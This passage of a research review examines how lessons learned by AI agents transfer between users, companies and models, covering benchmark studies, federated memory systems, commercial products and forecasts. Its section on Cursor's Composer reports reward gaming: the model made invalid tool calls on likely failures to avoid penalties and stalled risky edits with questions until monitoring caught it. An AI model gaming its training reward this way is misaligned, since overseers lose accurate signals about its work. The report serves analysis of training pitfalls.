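A larger library may be more useful. When Li, Bai and colleagues increased the number of contributing agents from two to four to eight, average accuracy on 60 questions rose from 40.4% to 47.2% to 55.0%. The total amount of experience also grew, so either change could explain the gain. Kim and colleagues likewise found that performance rose as they enlarged their pool from a quarter of its memories to all of them. Performance would rise this way if many of the useful lessons were rare.

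### When a lesson transfers

General wording seems to help. Insights did better on average than raw logs, and Agent KB scored 61.2% with rewritten entries and 58.2% with raw logs. These comparisons change the format of a memory along with its generality, so Kim and colleagues also compared insights with each other. They had a model guess the original task from each insight, and treated an insight as more specific if the guess was close. The most general 30% of insights gave an average success rate of 53.4% on three benchmarks, and the most specific 30% gave 52.3%. The difference is in the expected direction but very small.

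They also offer a mathematical argument. They divide a memory into a general part g and a specific part s, and define its level of abstraction as

A = |g|² / (|g|² + |s|²)

A memory's usefulness for a new task is then the match between the task and g, minus the match between the task and s. If the memory has a fixed size, making it more abstract replaces s with g, so its expected usefulness always rises. This result follows almost directly from subtracting the match with s, which amounts to assuming that specific details can only mislead in a new setting. But the lesson about Stripe's amounts is very specific and still helps at many firms.

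Details seem to do the most harm when the tools have changed. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*, tested this with 134 simulated household tasks. The agent, running a fairly small Qwen model, solved 72.4% of them without retrieved memories but 20.1% with full logs of earlier successes. The logs used an older set of commands, some of which no longer worked. Cutting the logs to about an eighth of their length raised success only to 23.1%. Correcting the outdated commands changed 19 of 877 lines and raised success to 82.1%.

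With logs collected under the current commands, the same agent solved 79.9% of tasks without any corrections. So detailed logs can transfer very well when the recipient uses the same tools. This may be why a pool of insights is safer across six different benchmarks. Two companies that run the same accounting software might do better to share exact steps, though they would first need to check that they run the same version.

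Similarity between agents may also affect how well lessons transfer. GPT-5-mini averaged 51.5% per attempt on three benchmarks without memory and 54.3% with insights from its own attempts. It averaged 52.8% with insights from Qwen3-Coder's attempts and 51.8% with insights from DeepSeek V3.2's. A possible explanation is that some of the lessons concern quirks of the model whose attempts they came from.

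The recipient also has to fit the lesson to its own task, though the evidence for this is less consistent. Agent KB lost its entire gain when Tang and colleagues removed the step that adapts retrieved lessons to the current problem. The agent that overwrote the C++ files had copied a command it should have adapted. But when Kim and colleagues had a model rewrite the retrieved insights for each new task, success on three benchmarks fell from 63.0% to 60.8%, a difference of about six tasks.

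The difference may lie in what information the system has when it adapts the lesson. Li, Zhang and colleagues had an exact list of which old commands corresponded to which new ones. Agent KB's helpers had already seen the agent attempt the task. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the model rewrote the insights before the agent started, when, they suggest, it is hard to predict what the agent will need. Similarly, a billing agent that has just started at a second company can't convert a rule about cents into the right rule for the new codebase until it has looked at how that codebase stores prices.

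An agent can recover from a poor transfer if it keeps learning in the new setting. *REINS* (2026) tested a system for planning a vehicle's path and found that most of its stored driving rules were unusable at first when it moved to a new kind of driving. The system recovered by learning new rules there, but not when the researchers switched that learning off. In *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026), an agent took over the memory of a user whose tasks had little in common with its own. Once it could update that memory as it worked, it did about as well as an agent that had started with no memory.

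## Experiments that share experience between users

The web experiment with 20 simulated users, described earlier, is part of a larger study by Hu and colleagues, who tested sharing on three benchmarks with four models. The study compared shared memory with each user's own memory, so it comes closest so far to directly measuring the pooling increment.

### How ShareMem prepares a lesson for other users

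The system, called ShareMem, separates two kinds of memory. A *preference* is one user's requirement, such as extra ice in drinks, and stays in that user's memory. An *experience* is a procedure for a type of task, with a list of the preferences that might matter for it, and is the only kind of memory that agents share.

Suppose an agent orders a milk tea for a user who likes it hot. A language model turns the record of the task into a draft lesson, replacing details specific to this user or order with named slots. The lesson is then to find out the user's {temperature} before ordering, with no mention of hot tea. The model compares the draft with up to five similar lessons in the same user's memory. It can add the draft, merge it with an old lesson, delete a lesson that turned out to be wrong, or change nothing.

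Only changes that pass this local stage go on to the shared pool. The model then compares them with similar shared lessons and decides again whether to keep them, since another user may already have contributed the same lesson.

When a second user's agent starts a task, it receives up to five lessons from its own memory and the shared pool combined. Lessons with the closest scope come first, so on the web benchmark the agent gets lessons about the same website, then lessons about related websites if there is room. The agent then fills the slots from its own user's preferences. It starts with up to ten preferences that match the task and can search for more as it works.

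### What each kind of memory added

In VitaBench 2.0, agents handle deliveries, in-store services and travel for 56 users with changing preferences. In MemoryCode, they write code that has to follow rules the user gave in earlier sessions. Mind2Web is the benchmark of recorded web pages, and it has no preferences. These are the results for Qwen 3.6-27B:

| Memory available to the agent | VitaBench 2.0 (tasks solved) | MemoryCode (score out of 100) | Mind2Web (correct steps) |
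|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | 2.6 | 36.9% |
| The user's preferences | 26.9% | 59.8 | – |
| Also the user's own experience | 26.9% | 66.4 | 43.1% |
| Also other users' experience | 29.1% | 69.3 | 47.2% |

Sharing experience between users raised one model's scores on the three benchmarks by 2.2, 2.9 and 4.1 points. The other three models also gained on every benchmark, by 0.2 to 3.8 points. Some of these gains are small enough to be chance, but it is harder to attribute all twelve to chance. The twelve results are not fully independent, though, because the models all worked on the same tasks.

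Preferences account for 20 of the 22 points gained on VitaBench and 57 of the 67 on MemoryCode. Both benchmarks were designed to test whether agents follow users' preferences, so these results don't show that most of what an agent learns at work is local.

The zero gain from a user's own experience on VitaBench is also less surprising given how little experience each agent had. Agents started with none and learned only from tasks they had completed perfectly. With about 14 tasks per user and a 27% success rate, a typical agent would have had about four successes to learn from by the end, while the shared pool could draw on more than 200. The experiment therefore partly compares a small memory with a large one.

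On MemoryCode, the shared lessons seem to have helped mainly by telling agents what to look up. Experience, both the user's own and other people's, added 9.5 points when agents could search the user's rules while they worked, but only 1.4 when they had just the first ten rules. Agents that couldn't search also had only one turn, which may explain part of the difference. The highest-scoring of the three groups of 20 users ended up with only one lesson in its shared pool. This fits Baxter's theory, in which a learner can learn from other tasks what to check but has to find the answers locally.

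Cleaning up the lessons before sharing them also mattered. When Hu and colleagues wrote raw sessions into the shared pool, agents averaged 65.6 on MemoryCode, slightly below the 66.4 they averaged without sharing.

A vendor might gain as much by making better use of what it already knows about each user as by sharing experience between users. Giving the agent all of the user's extracted rules at once, with no shared experience, scored 3.2 points higher on MemoryCode than ShareMem did. ShareMem also did worse on VitaBench than giving the agent the user's full history.

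### When users already know the website

The 4.1 points on Mind2Web come from an extreme case, in which no user had experience with the websites in their own test tasks. To test less extreme cases, Hu and colleagues kept the same 1,009 training demonstrations and 252 test tasks but divided them among the 20 users in three ways.

In the first division, one user received all the demonstrations for a website and a different user received its test tasks. In the second, the researchers assigned tasks to users essentially at random. In the third, they distributed each website's demonstrations and test tasks to the users in the same order, so almost anyone tested on a website also had a demonstration of it.

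Coverage rose from 0% to about 50% and then 99% across these divisions, while the gain from sharing fell to 1.3 points and then to about zero. The order was the same in all three runs. Partial pooling predicts a decline, but this one was unusually fast. Each user had about 50 demonstrations, and the test tasks covered at least 58 websites, so in the third division a user probably had only one or two demonstrations of any given website. Even so, other users' demonstrations added nothing measurable. In the refund example, an agent with one local observation still had a lot to gain from the pool, because refund delays vary. A menu is usually in the same place on the next visit, so seeing it once may be enough.

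When Hu and colleagues checked one run of the first division, 95% of the lessons that agents received were about the website they were working on. This is local knowledge, but many users can share it. Experience of other websites alone raised the agents' score from 36.9% to 43.1%, while lessons mostly from the right website raised it to 47.2%. This suggests that roughly 60% of the improvement, or 6.2 of the 10.3 points, can come from experience that transfers between websites. Some of those 6.2 points may come from learning what kind of answer the benchmark expects, because the agents also saw sample demonstrations.

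Drawing lessons from the same website also mattered less when agents already had a few lessons about it. Choosing lessons by similarity alone, with no priority for the same website, reduced the share of same-site lessons to 59%. This lowered Qwen's score by about 0.9 points but did not lower the score of another model, Gemma 4.

These users were portions of a benchmark, not real people, and differed only in their tasks. An employee who uses the same few websites every day would probably have high coverage on most of their work, and would gain from sharing mainly when something new came up. The agents also chose each action on a recorded page instead of operating a live website, so a mistake in one step could not affect the next.

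### Bad evidence and other people's preferences

The Mind2Web demonstrations came from people. Hu and colleagues replaced them with records of agents attempting the same tasks without memory, including their mistakes. The share of correct steps fell by 5.9 points with sharing and by 1.5 without it, so the gain from sharing in this test shrank from 4.7 points to 0.3. This is probably because the shared lessons were about the specific website being used, where a wrong instruction leads directly to a wrong click. For a vendor that wants to pool what its agents learn by themselves, the 0.3 is more relevant than the 4.1.

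Filtering the attempts helped to some extent. In another test, agents started with empty memories and kept only attempts in which enough of the steps were correct. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% cut the shared pool from about 190 attempts to 43 and increased the gain from sharing from 0.7 points to 2.8. About half of that increase came from a fall in the comparison score, since the stricter filter left users with fewer lessons of their own. The filter also required a record of the correct steps, which a deployed system usually wouldn't have.

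When Hu and colleagues also showed agents other people's labelled preferences, as described earlier, they reserved seven of the ten places for the agent's own user. All four models still did worse on average, on both benchmarks, than with shared experience alone. In one case, a user's memory included a request for extra ice in a milk tea. The agent ordered the drink hot because another user had once ordered it that way, and described this as the first user's own preference.

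An automated audit of failed tasks confirmed this kind of mix-up in 235 of 6,809 cases on VitaBench and 166 of 4,904 on MemoryCode, or about 3.4% of each. For Gemma on MemoryCode, it was 10.7%. The audit counted a case only if a model reached the same verdict three times, and nobody measured how many mix-ups it missed. Mix-ups may not explain the whole drop in scores, because other people's preferences also took places that the user's own could have filled.

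### Other ways to separate local from shared

ShareMem uses a language model to identify which details are personal. Other systems separate personal from shared information differently, and many of them build on federated learning, in which several parties train a model together without sharing their raw data.

*FedWorld* (Hou, 2026) shares abstract rules about what actions lead to. *FederatedSkill* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shares edits to skill files, the written instructions an agent loads for a type of task. *SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collects whole sessions and builds a single library from them. *FDLoRA* (2024) and *FedALT* (2025) train shared and private adapters side by side.

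| System | What users share | What they keep | Who decides | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareMem (Hu and colleagues) | Procedures with slots | Preferences | A language model, first for the user and then for the pool | 0.2 to 4.1 points over own experience |
| FedWorld (Hou) | Rules about the effects of actions | Raw records, names and details | A server that counts supporting and contradicting users | 11.2 and 14.6 points over own experience |
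| FederatedSkill (Yang and colleagues) | Edits to skill files, with the task's score | Session records and task data | The user's model writes the edit, and a server agent adapts it for each recipient | 3.0 to 8.4 points over own experience |
| SkillClaw (Ma and colleagues) | Whole session records | Nothing from the session | A central agent, followed by a nightly test | 6.3 to 11.8 points over the first day |
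| Paired adapters | One set of trained weights | Another set, and the data | The designer chooses which weights to share | Better on average, but some users can do worse than alone (*FedALT*) |

The gains are not comparable, because the tasks, the models and the starting points differ.

A rule in FedWorld describes what an action does in a given state and under given conditions. For example, cancelling an order after it has shipped might lead to a refund at one shop and store credit at another. To decide how widely a rule applies, the server counts only users who could encounter the situation. It treats the rule as valid for everyone if at least three of these users support it, supporters make up at least 60% of the group, and no more than 10% of the group contradict it. Otherwise, the rule may apply to a cluster of similar users or stay private to the user it came from. The server withholds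 the rule if the evidence is unclear. A user's own reliable rule always takes priority over shared rules.

Hou tested this with 11 artificial retail and airline clients that followed different policies. When a client lacked its own rule for a case, sharing through FedWorld raised its prediction accuracy from 71% to 84%, while pooling every rule raised it to 79%. When the correct rule for a client differed from the majority's, pooling every rule lowered accuracy from 69% to 56%, while FedWorld raised it to 72%. A second test with 12 simulated households showed the same pattern with larger differences.

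Filtering also has a cost, which Hou expresses as

net gain = (1 − β)p₊ − αp₋

Here p₊ is the share of cases that a client gets wrong on its own but a suitable shared rule would fix, and p₋ is the share that it gets right on its own but could get wrong with an unsuitable rule. The filter blocks a fraction β of the suitable rules and lets through a fraction α of the unsuitable ones.

With invented numbers, if p₊ is 20% and p₋ is 10%, the net gain without a filter is 10 points. A filter that blocks a fifth of the suitable rules and lets through a tenth of the unsuitable ones raises it to 15. But if p₋ is only 2%, the same filter lowers the net gain from 18 points to 15.8. Whether to filter therefore depends on how often companies' rules conflict in practice. We can't learn that from the experiment, because Hou built the clients to have conflicts.

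Counting also best protects clients that have already discovered their own exceptions. A new shop that gives store credit has no records yet that contradict the majority's refund rule, so it would probably receive and follow that rule.

**Adapting each lesson to the recipient.** Yang and colleagues tested three clients on 166 office and data tasks in 20 families. Each client improved its own skill files from task to task, either alone or with edits from the other two. When all three ran the same model, sharing raised average success from 37.4% to 45.8%. The average gain was 5.8 points with three different models, and 4.8 points when the software around the models also differed. The identical clients had no special expertise to share with each other, so part of the benefit may come from having three times as many attempts to learn from.

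The 44.4% gain in the abstract comes from one model on one family of nine tasks, where it went from solving four to solving eight. Some of the other gains may also be too high, because the data in one appendix come from "the run that supplied the best performing cell", which suggests that Yang and colleagues picked the best of several runs for at least some results.

Adapting the skills to each client seems to have mattered more than sharing them. On five of the families, with 41 tasks between them, the three models solved 20, 20 and 16 tasks using only their own experience. They solved 20, 23 and 18 with one shared skill file, and 24, 27 and 23 with files adapted to each client. These families gained more than average from sharing, so the size of the effect isn't typical. The clients differed in their models but not their employers, so the experiment shows how to adapt a lesson to a different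 agent but provides little evidence about adapting it to a different company.

One shared lesson helped after a client reworded it. In a production-planning task, the prompt gave the starting backlog and the first period's demand as a single total. Qwen's client worked out that it had to subtract the demand, but its rule referred to week 4, the first week in that task. After seeing another version of the task, the client changed "week 4" to "first period". Four rounds later, an agent running Kimi K2.5 used the rule to solve a task that the same model failed on its own because it counted the demand twice.

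Another lesson stayed too specific. It was a table of field names for retail categories, departments, assets and schools. Kimi's client received the table from a peer and then got a task about data-center hardware, which the table did not cover. The client used the generic name `removed_ids` where the task required `decommissioned_servers`, and failed. Qwen's client had not received the table, so it read the names from the task and passed.

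Sharing edits instead of sessions also protected most private details. In an audit of 1,123 sensitive details, about 5% appeared in the edits that clients sent, compared with 52% in ordinary summaries.

SkillClaw keeps one library of skills for all its users. A central agent compares successful and failed sessions that used the same skill, then revises the skill, creates a new one or changes nothing. At night, the system tests each revision against the current version and adopts it only if it does better. Ma and colleagues ran this for six simulated days with eight users, and scores rose in all four task categories they reported.

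These gains don't measure how much pooling adds, because the baseline is the first day, not users who learned only from their own sessions. Some of the rise also looks like chance. Search scores rose from 30.0% to 34.6% after the third night and safety scores from 24% to 32% after the fourth, although the system didn't change the skills on either night. Because the system carries forward the best result so far, luck can raise the reported figures but not lower them.

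Some of the adopted skills were also quite local. The only one adopted for creative tasks was an instruction to check the benchmark's own working folder, `/tmp_workspace`. All eight users could benefit from it only because they shared an environment. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) adds that SkillClaw's released code summarizes every session, whether or not it went well, so a good result depends on the later checks.

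In *FDLoRA*, each client trains two adapters and uploads only one. The server averages the uploaded adapters, and each client then combines the average with its private adapter. In *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters* (2026), each client instead shares changes to the base model and keeps its whole adapter private.

This approach separates shared lessons from local ones largely by averaging, without anyone examining individual lessons. Suppose three clients need the same number in the model to rise by 5, 6 and 7. The shared part can rise by 6, and the private parts supply −1, 0 and +1. If one client needs a rise of 6 and another a fall of 6, the average is zero and the private parts have to supply the full changes. In *PFAdapter* (2026), the designer decides in advance to share the weights that determine which parts of the input the model attends to, and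 to keep private the weights that determine what it takes from them.

*Communication-Efficient Personalized Adaptation via Federated-Local Model Merging* (2026) divides each client's knowledge into a general part and a personal part. Knowledge of one website or payment product fits neither part, because only some clients need it. Averaging across all clients also works less well the more they differ. *FedLAFP* (2026) found this on an artificial problem where the correct shared part was known, and *Federated Agent Optimization* (2026), an overview of such methods, reports the same theoretical result for agents trained by reinforcement learning. One remedy is to average only within groups of similar clients. *P-FedSkill* (2026) describes a system called FedSkill that does this.

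## What deployed products keep local and what they pool

Companies that sell agents to many customers also have to decide how widely to apply each lesson an agent learns. Some limit it to one codebase or one person, some train a single model on feedback from many users, and some train a separate model for each client. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from the companies themselves, which have an interest in reporting good results. Its advantage over the experiments is that it comes from real people using the agents for their own work.

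### Memory that stays in one repository

GitHub (2026) built a memory that several of its Copilot agents share. One agent writes code, another reviews proposed changes, and a third works from the command line. When an agent discovers something likely to matter again, it saves a short fact, the reason it matters, and citations to the lines of code that support it. In one example, the reviewing agent sees an experienced developer update the same version number in the client, the server and the documentation, and saves the rule that the three must match. If a newer colleague later changes only one of them, the agent can point out the other two.

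At the start of a session, the software adds the repository's most recent facts to the model's prompt. The agent has instructions to check the cited lines before it relies on a fact. If the code contradicts the fact, the agent saves a corrected version. If the fact holds and is useful, the agent saves it again, which renews its date. Copilot deletes facts that go unused for 28 days, according to GitHub's documentation.

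These checks could catch some of the stale knowledge that misled agents after the database migration in Continual Learning Bench. But they work only for facts that can be checked against the code, which is unlikely to show, for example, whether a team still avoids releases at the end of the month.

GitHub also planted false facts that cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. It reports that agents consistently noticed and corrected them, but doesn't say how many cases it tested. A false fact with a plausible citation would have been a harder test.

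Facts can enter a repository's memory only through the work of people who can edit that repository, and agents can use them only there. Within the repository, the memory pools what different agents learn while working for different colleagues.

The best evidence that memory helps comes from GitHub's A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product in live use. Developers accepted 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes into the codebase when it had memory and 83% when it didn't. Positive feedback on the reviewing agent's comments rose from 75% to 77% with memory. GitHub reports p-values below 0.00001 for both differences but no sample sizes. If the two groups were equal in size and each change or comment were independent, those p-values would require at least about 900 proposed changes per group for the first result and about 18,000 rated comments per group for the second. But changes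 from the same developer or repository probably tend to succeed or fail together, so the results may be less certain than the p-values suggest.

Seven points is a much larger effect than researchers found when they gave agents instruction files about a repository. One possible reason is that the agents saved facts that came up during real work. Another is that a person decides whether to merge a change, so knowing the team's conventions can help even when it doesn't affect test results.

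The seven-point gain is local. Measuring how much pooling colleagues' sessions adds would require a comparison group in which each developer's memory is built only from their own work.

### Preferences that follow a person

Until May 2026, Copilot's memory covered only repositories. That month, GitHub's *Copilot Memory supports user preferences for Pro, Pro+ users* (2026) announced that it could also store personal preferences, such as how someone likes to structure proposed changes. These preferences follow the user across repositories without affecting anyone else. In June, GitHub's *Copilot Memory supports user preferences for Business, Enterprise* (2026) announced the same feature for companies, whose administrators can export or delete the stored preferences.

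Each preference Copilot stores belongs to the organization paying for the user's license at the time. Copilot later retrieves only the preferences that belong to whoever is paying for the license then. A programmer who works for two companies may therefore have to teach Copilot the same preference twice.

The table compares these boundaries with where each lesson from the invented billing job is useful. Its last column assumes that Copilot stores the programmer's taste as a preference and every other lesson as a fact about the repository.

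| Lesson | Where it holds | How far Copilot's memory carries it |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices are in `bil_inv_2` | This database | This repository |
| One programmer wants pnpm, never npm | All her projects | Her projects under the same paying organization |
| Refunds over $500 need a second signature | The whole company | The repository where an agent learned it |
| Stripe takes dollar amounts in cents | Every firm that charges dollars through Stripe | The repository where an agent learned it |

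The table name is available where it is useful, and the programmer's preference mostly is too. The refund rule and the Stripe lesson are unavailable in many of the places where they would help. An agent in the same company's next repository would have to learn them again or get them from a file that someone maintains by hand.

Microsoft's *Continual Learning for AI Coding Agents*, an add-on, also divides lessons between two stores. The local store stays with a repository and holds its conventions, common mistakes and team preferences. The global store holds general preferences and patterns about which tools work or fail. It carries over between one developer's projects but isn't shared with other developers.

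The add-on sorts lessons by subject, which can put them at the wrong level. If the command-line tool fails four times in one session, the add-on saves the note "bash frequently fails" and shows it to the agent next time. The add-on puts tool failures in the global store, but these might have come from one project's broken setup. An example of a local note gives the correct name of a parameter, `semantic_configuration_name`. This looks like a fact about a software library, so it would help anyone who calls that library, but neither store can pass it on to them.

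Microsoft's guide includes no test results, and the add-on's page in the skills.sh directory, *Continual Learning for AI Coding Agents*, lists only 81 installs. The add-on is therefore better evidence of how engineers think about the problem than of what works.

### One model trained on many people's use

Cursor, which makes a code editor, pools its users' experience through training. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes training the model on which suggestions users accept and reject.

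*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar method for Composer, Cursor's agent model. The team releases a version, collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from its sessions, and converts users' reactions into rewards. They then adjust all the model's weights and test the new version for regressions before releasing it. One cycle takes about five hours.

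In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and response time fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't give sample sizes or say whether the first two figures are percentage points or relative changes. Comparing the 2.28% with Copilot's seven points doesn't show that local memory is worth more than pooled training, because Copilot's comparison group had no memory, while Composer was already a trained coding model before these updates.

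As with averaged adapters, companies' opposing demands partly cancel out, and a table name that matters at only one company has little effect. So the updates probably teach the model mostly what many users have in common, such as when they want a clarifying question and what makes them undo an edit. This fits Jackson and colleagues' reason for training on real sessions, that a programmer's computer is much easier to simulate than the programmer.

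Pooling by training can also spread a bad habit to every user with the next release, whereas a bad note in one repository's memory affects the people who work there. At first, the system discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call, so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid the penalty. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues corrected both problems, the second after monitoring showed that the model was editing less.

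They are also exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations or types of work whose coding patterns differ from the average.

### A separate model for each client

Applied Compute trains models for companies on each client's own tasks and standards. Its *Automating Merchant Onboarding at DoorDash* (2026) describes one for DoorDash, a food delivery company that converts restaurants' photos and PDFs into structured menus. DoorDash's experts disagreed about how to build a menu from a messy original, but agreed much more easily on whether a finished menu was correct. The two companies therefore built an automated grader that applied the experts' rules, then used its scores to train a model that corrects menus.

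DoorDash then ran an A/B test in which human reviewers graded the menus. The share of low-quality menus fell by roughly 30%, according to Applied Compute. The company doesn't publish the number of menus or the original error rate, so the share could have fallen from 10% to 7% or from 1% to 0.7%.

Some of what this model learned is specific to DoorDash's style rules, but some of it is probably useful elsewhere. For example, it learned that a taco dinner with rice, beans and salad belongs in a different category from tacos alone. Any company that digitizes menus could use that distinction. The test measures the combined effect of both kinds of lesson.

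Another of Applied Compute's clients needed its agent to learn something much more local. *Bringing Continual Learning into Enterprises* (Denton, 2026) describes a coding agent that had to format links in an unusual way because of the client's own software. Rewarding the right format, or training on examples of it, made the agent worse at coding in general. The researchers instead let the model attempt a task, wrote a hint about the links in that attempt, and trained the model to behave as it would with the hint. Correct links rose from about 15% to about 80%. Giving the same general reminder on every attempt helped far less. This lesson would not help a client whose software expects ordinary links, and it might make the agent less useful to them.

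Engram trains adapters for teams on the documents and conversations in their shared workspaces. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Memory and Continual Learning*, co-founder Dan Biderman said this can cut the text a model has to process by a factor of 100, because the model no longer rereads the same files. In a press release carried by Venture Capital Access Online, a co-founder of Notion, which is testing Engram's models in its workspace software, put the reduction at about a factor of ten. Neither figure comes with a published test. Both mainly concern cost, and Notion's co-founder describes the quality as approaching that of the best general models. The savings are plausible, since agents in the experiments made fewer lookups once they knew a setting.

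Trajectory, which sells tools for this kind of training, tries to sort each piece of feedback by who could use it. In the talk *Continual Learning*, Karanam gave the example of a tool call that repeatedly fails. He would train the fix into the model because the failure affects everyone who uses the tool. If one user never wants the agent to delegate work to a second agent, he would keep that preference in the text the model reads. But he would also keep out of the weights the fact that a stock exchange has delisted a company, even though it is true for every customer. Where a firm stores a lesson therefore doesn't reliably show how widely the lesson applies.

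ZenML's *Rapid Post-Training of Open-Weight Models for Legal AI Applications* summarizes another Trajectory result, this one on legal work. After training, an open model fully passed 5.8% of legal tasks it had not trained on, up from none. This is some evidence that lessons carry over between tasks within a trade, but we can infer little from it about what a model can learn from one law firm.

### Useless elsewhere, or only confidential?

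Engram's other co-founder on the podcast, Jessy Lin, gave two reasons for training separate models. Much of what people want a model to learn is private, and some of it conflicts with what another company wants. If lessons were pooled, a private one might help another company a great deal, but one that conflicts with that company's practice would do harm. When a product keeps both kinds inside one company, outsiders can't tell them apart.

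Vendors promise business customers this kind of separation. GitHub says everything in Copilot's memory "remains scoped to the billing entity under which it was generated". Applied Compute's *The Best AI is Built, Not Bought* tells clients, "You decide what trains, what deploys, and what memory is retained", and says they can opt out of training at any time. Trajectory's customers control which data enters training, according to AI Engineer's *Trajectory*. These promises come from product announcements, sales material and a company profile, and signed contracts could be stricter or looser. The host of Karanam's talk suggested that most application companies have data arrangements that make it very hard to learn across customers, and Karanam agreed that the problem was extremely important.

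Applied Compute's *Unlocking Real-Time Bug Detection at Cognition* (2026) describes a bug-finding model built for the software company Cognition. The model trained in a copy of Cognition's code editor, Windsurf, but only on code from public repositories. It also learned to answer quickly, because training penalized slow answers based on how long people using an early internal version waited before doing something else. About half had moved on within five seconds. Applied Compute reports that the model finds bugs ten times faster than the only existing model that had met Cognition's standard.

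So the training drew on the editor's tools and the habits of its early users, but not on any customer's code. That code probably contains mistakes that other customers also make, so its absence from the training data doesn't show that its lessons were too local to be useful.

The share of lessons a product pools could be a misleading measure of how many would transfer. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that agents at many companies learn 1,000 lessons, 300 of which would help at other companies, and confidentiality keeps 250 of those 300 local. If the vendor shares only the other 50, it pools 5% of the lessons, although 30% would have been useful elsewhere. For real products, the pooled share isn't a safe lower limit on what transfers either, because vendors can also share lessons that turn out to help nobody.

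Confidentiality may also hold back the lessons that transfer best. Applied Compute argues that a company's lasting advantage comes from owning the feedback loop between its product and its model. A client that accepts this has good reason to protect a better way of reading messy menus, because it would work for a competitor too. It has much less reason to hide the name of its invoice table, except perhaps for security.

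There may be ways to share some of these lessons without sharing the data. Karanam described generating artificial examples that resemble a customer's data, checking how closely the two match overall, and training only on the artificial ones. He gave no figures for how much of the benefit this preserves. On Sequoia Capital's podcast, Biderman imagined employees taking some of the skills they had developed with a company's agents to their next job, after removing anything that belonged to the company. He called this a "holy grail", so Engram presumably can't do it yet.

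Product designs show what firms have found worth building. Copilot's memory first covered repositories and added personal preferences about four months later, while Cursor began with pooled training and is now looking at versions for particular organizations. By one company's account, Copilot's merge rates show that local memory can help in ordinary work. None of these tests measures how many lessons would transfer if customers allowed sharing.

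A large company with many repositories could help answer part of that question. It could let Copilot share facts across a random half of its repositories and keep facts within each repository, as usual, in the other half, then compare how often developers merged the agent's changes. The company would own all the code, so confidentiality would matter much less, although some teams might still have to keep their work from others. The result would show how much lessons from one repository help in others at the same company, where shared rules and software probably make transfer easier than between competitors.

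## What forecasters assume about pooled experience

Some forecasts of AI progress assume that lessons from one workplace would help a great deal in others. The best known is from Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who hosts a podcast about AI. He thinks once models can learn on the job, merging what all the copies learn could be enough to produce a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person. His critics mostly accept that copies could share lessons, but they doubt the lessons would contain much that a model doesn't already know and couldn't learn more easily some other way.

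### One model that has worked in every job

In his June 2025 essay, Patel argues that people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practice. He had spent over 100 hours building tools to clean up podcast transcripts and pick clips to post, and he rated language models five out of ten at such tasks. He still employed human editors, who had worked out for themselves what excited him and what his audience liked.

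Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. Copies of one model would then work in different jobs and learn each one. Unlike people, they could merge what they had learned, so that one model would know how to do every job. He concluded that such a model "might functionally become a superintelligence quite rapidly", without any further progress in algorithms.

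Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agrees with part of this. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he compared the system he envisions to a superintelligent 15-year-old, an eager student who knows very little and learns to be a programmer or a doctor. This is good evidence that he expects AIs to learn their jobs at work. But Patel brought up merging, asking whether it would cause an intelligence explosion. Sutskever replied that rapid economic growth was likely but that its speed was hard to predict, partly because the world is big and different parts of it move at different speeds. His reply is only weak evidence that he expects much from pooling.

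In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) describes how agents' learning might be merged, an idea he credits to the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Agents would bring what they had learned back to a "hive mind" model, which would train on it in batches. Each agent could stay specialized, combining a shared core of reasoning ability with whatever else its job required.

Su's proposal is similar but starts from a shortage of data. Su claims that developers have exhausted the public text they train on, and that private workplaces could supply new training signal on the scale of the internet. Yet Su also argues that workplaces are too varied, and change too quickly, for one fixed model to capture them all. Both claims can be true only if the general model learns something from workplaces other than the specifics of how each company works.

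In Su's description, an expert knows that scheduling a meeting takes more than finding an empty slot, because authority, priorities and urgency all matter. An agent could use that insight at any company, although it would still have to learn whose meetings come first at each one. Su also hopes that companies will turn their agents' experience into a competitive advantage and keep control of it, which would give them a reason not to send it back.

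### What the next model would know anyway

A 2026 LessWrong forum post, *Prosaic Continual Learning*, takes nearly the opposite view. It describes what an agent learns on the job as mainly "specific, non-generalisable data" about one deployment, such as a company's preference for messages in German. An agent can keep this in notes. In an example with invented figures, an agent that does ten tasks a day and saves 1,000 tokens of notes from each would take 50 days to fill half of a million-token context window. It could keep the details in files and open them only when needed. By the time the space ran out, the developer might have released a better model, which would compress the notes and use them.

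On this view, general ability improves only when a new model comes out. Sharing notes between companies would then add little, because the notes are local.

Developers can also teach much of the general part before a model starts work. Patel describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments, in which models learn to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He also quotes Millidge on the billions of dollars paid to doctors and other experts to write questions and worked answers. In a reply to Patel's June essay, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected methods like these to compensate for models' slow learning, partly because a developer can teach a skill once and deploy it in every copy.

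Greenblatt also thought that on most useful tasks, something other than weak on-the-job learning was holding AIs back. His example, from mid-2025, was that agents couldn't match a software engineer who had three hours to work. Models have improved a lot since then, but his argument doesn't depend on the example. If agents fail mainly because they are confused, a better base model will help more than a shared folder of lessons. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, quoted in Transformer, likewise expects that developers only need to keep scaling their systems to get something indistinguishable from human learning.

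Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, adds that once the technology is ready and he has worked out how to make an AI do something, "it's done". If each user has to set up a task only once, other users' experience can save them at most that setup work.

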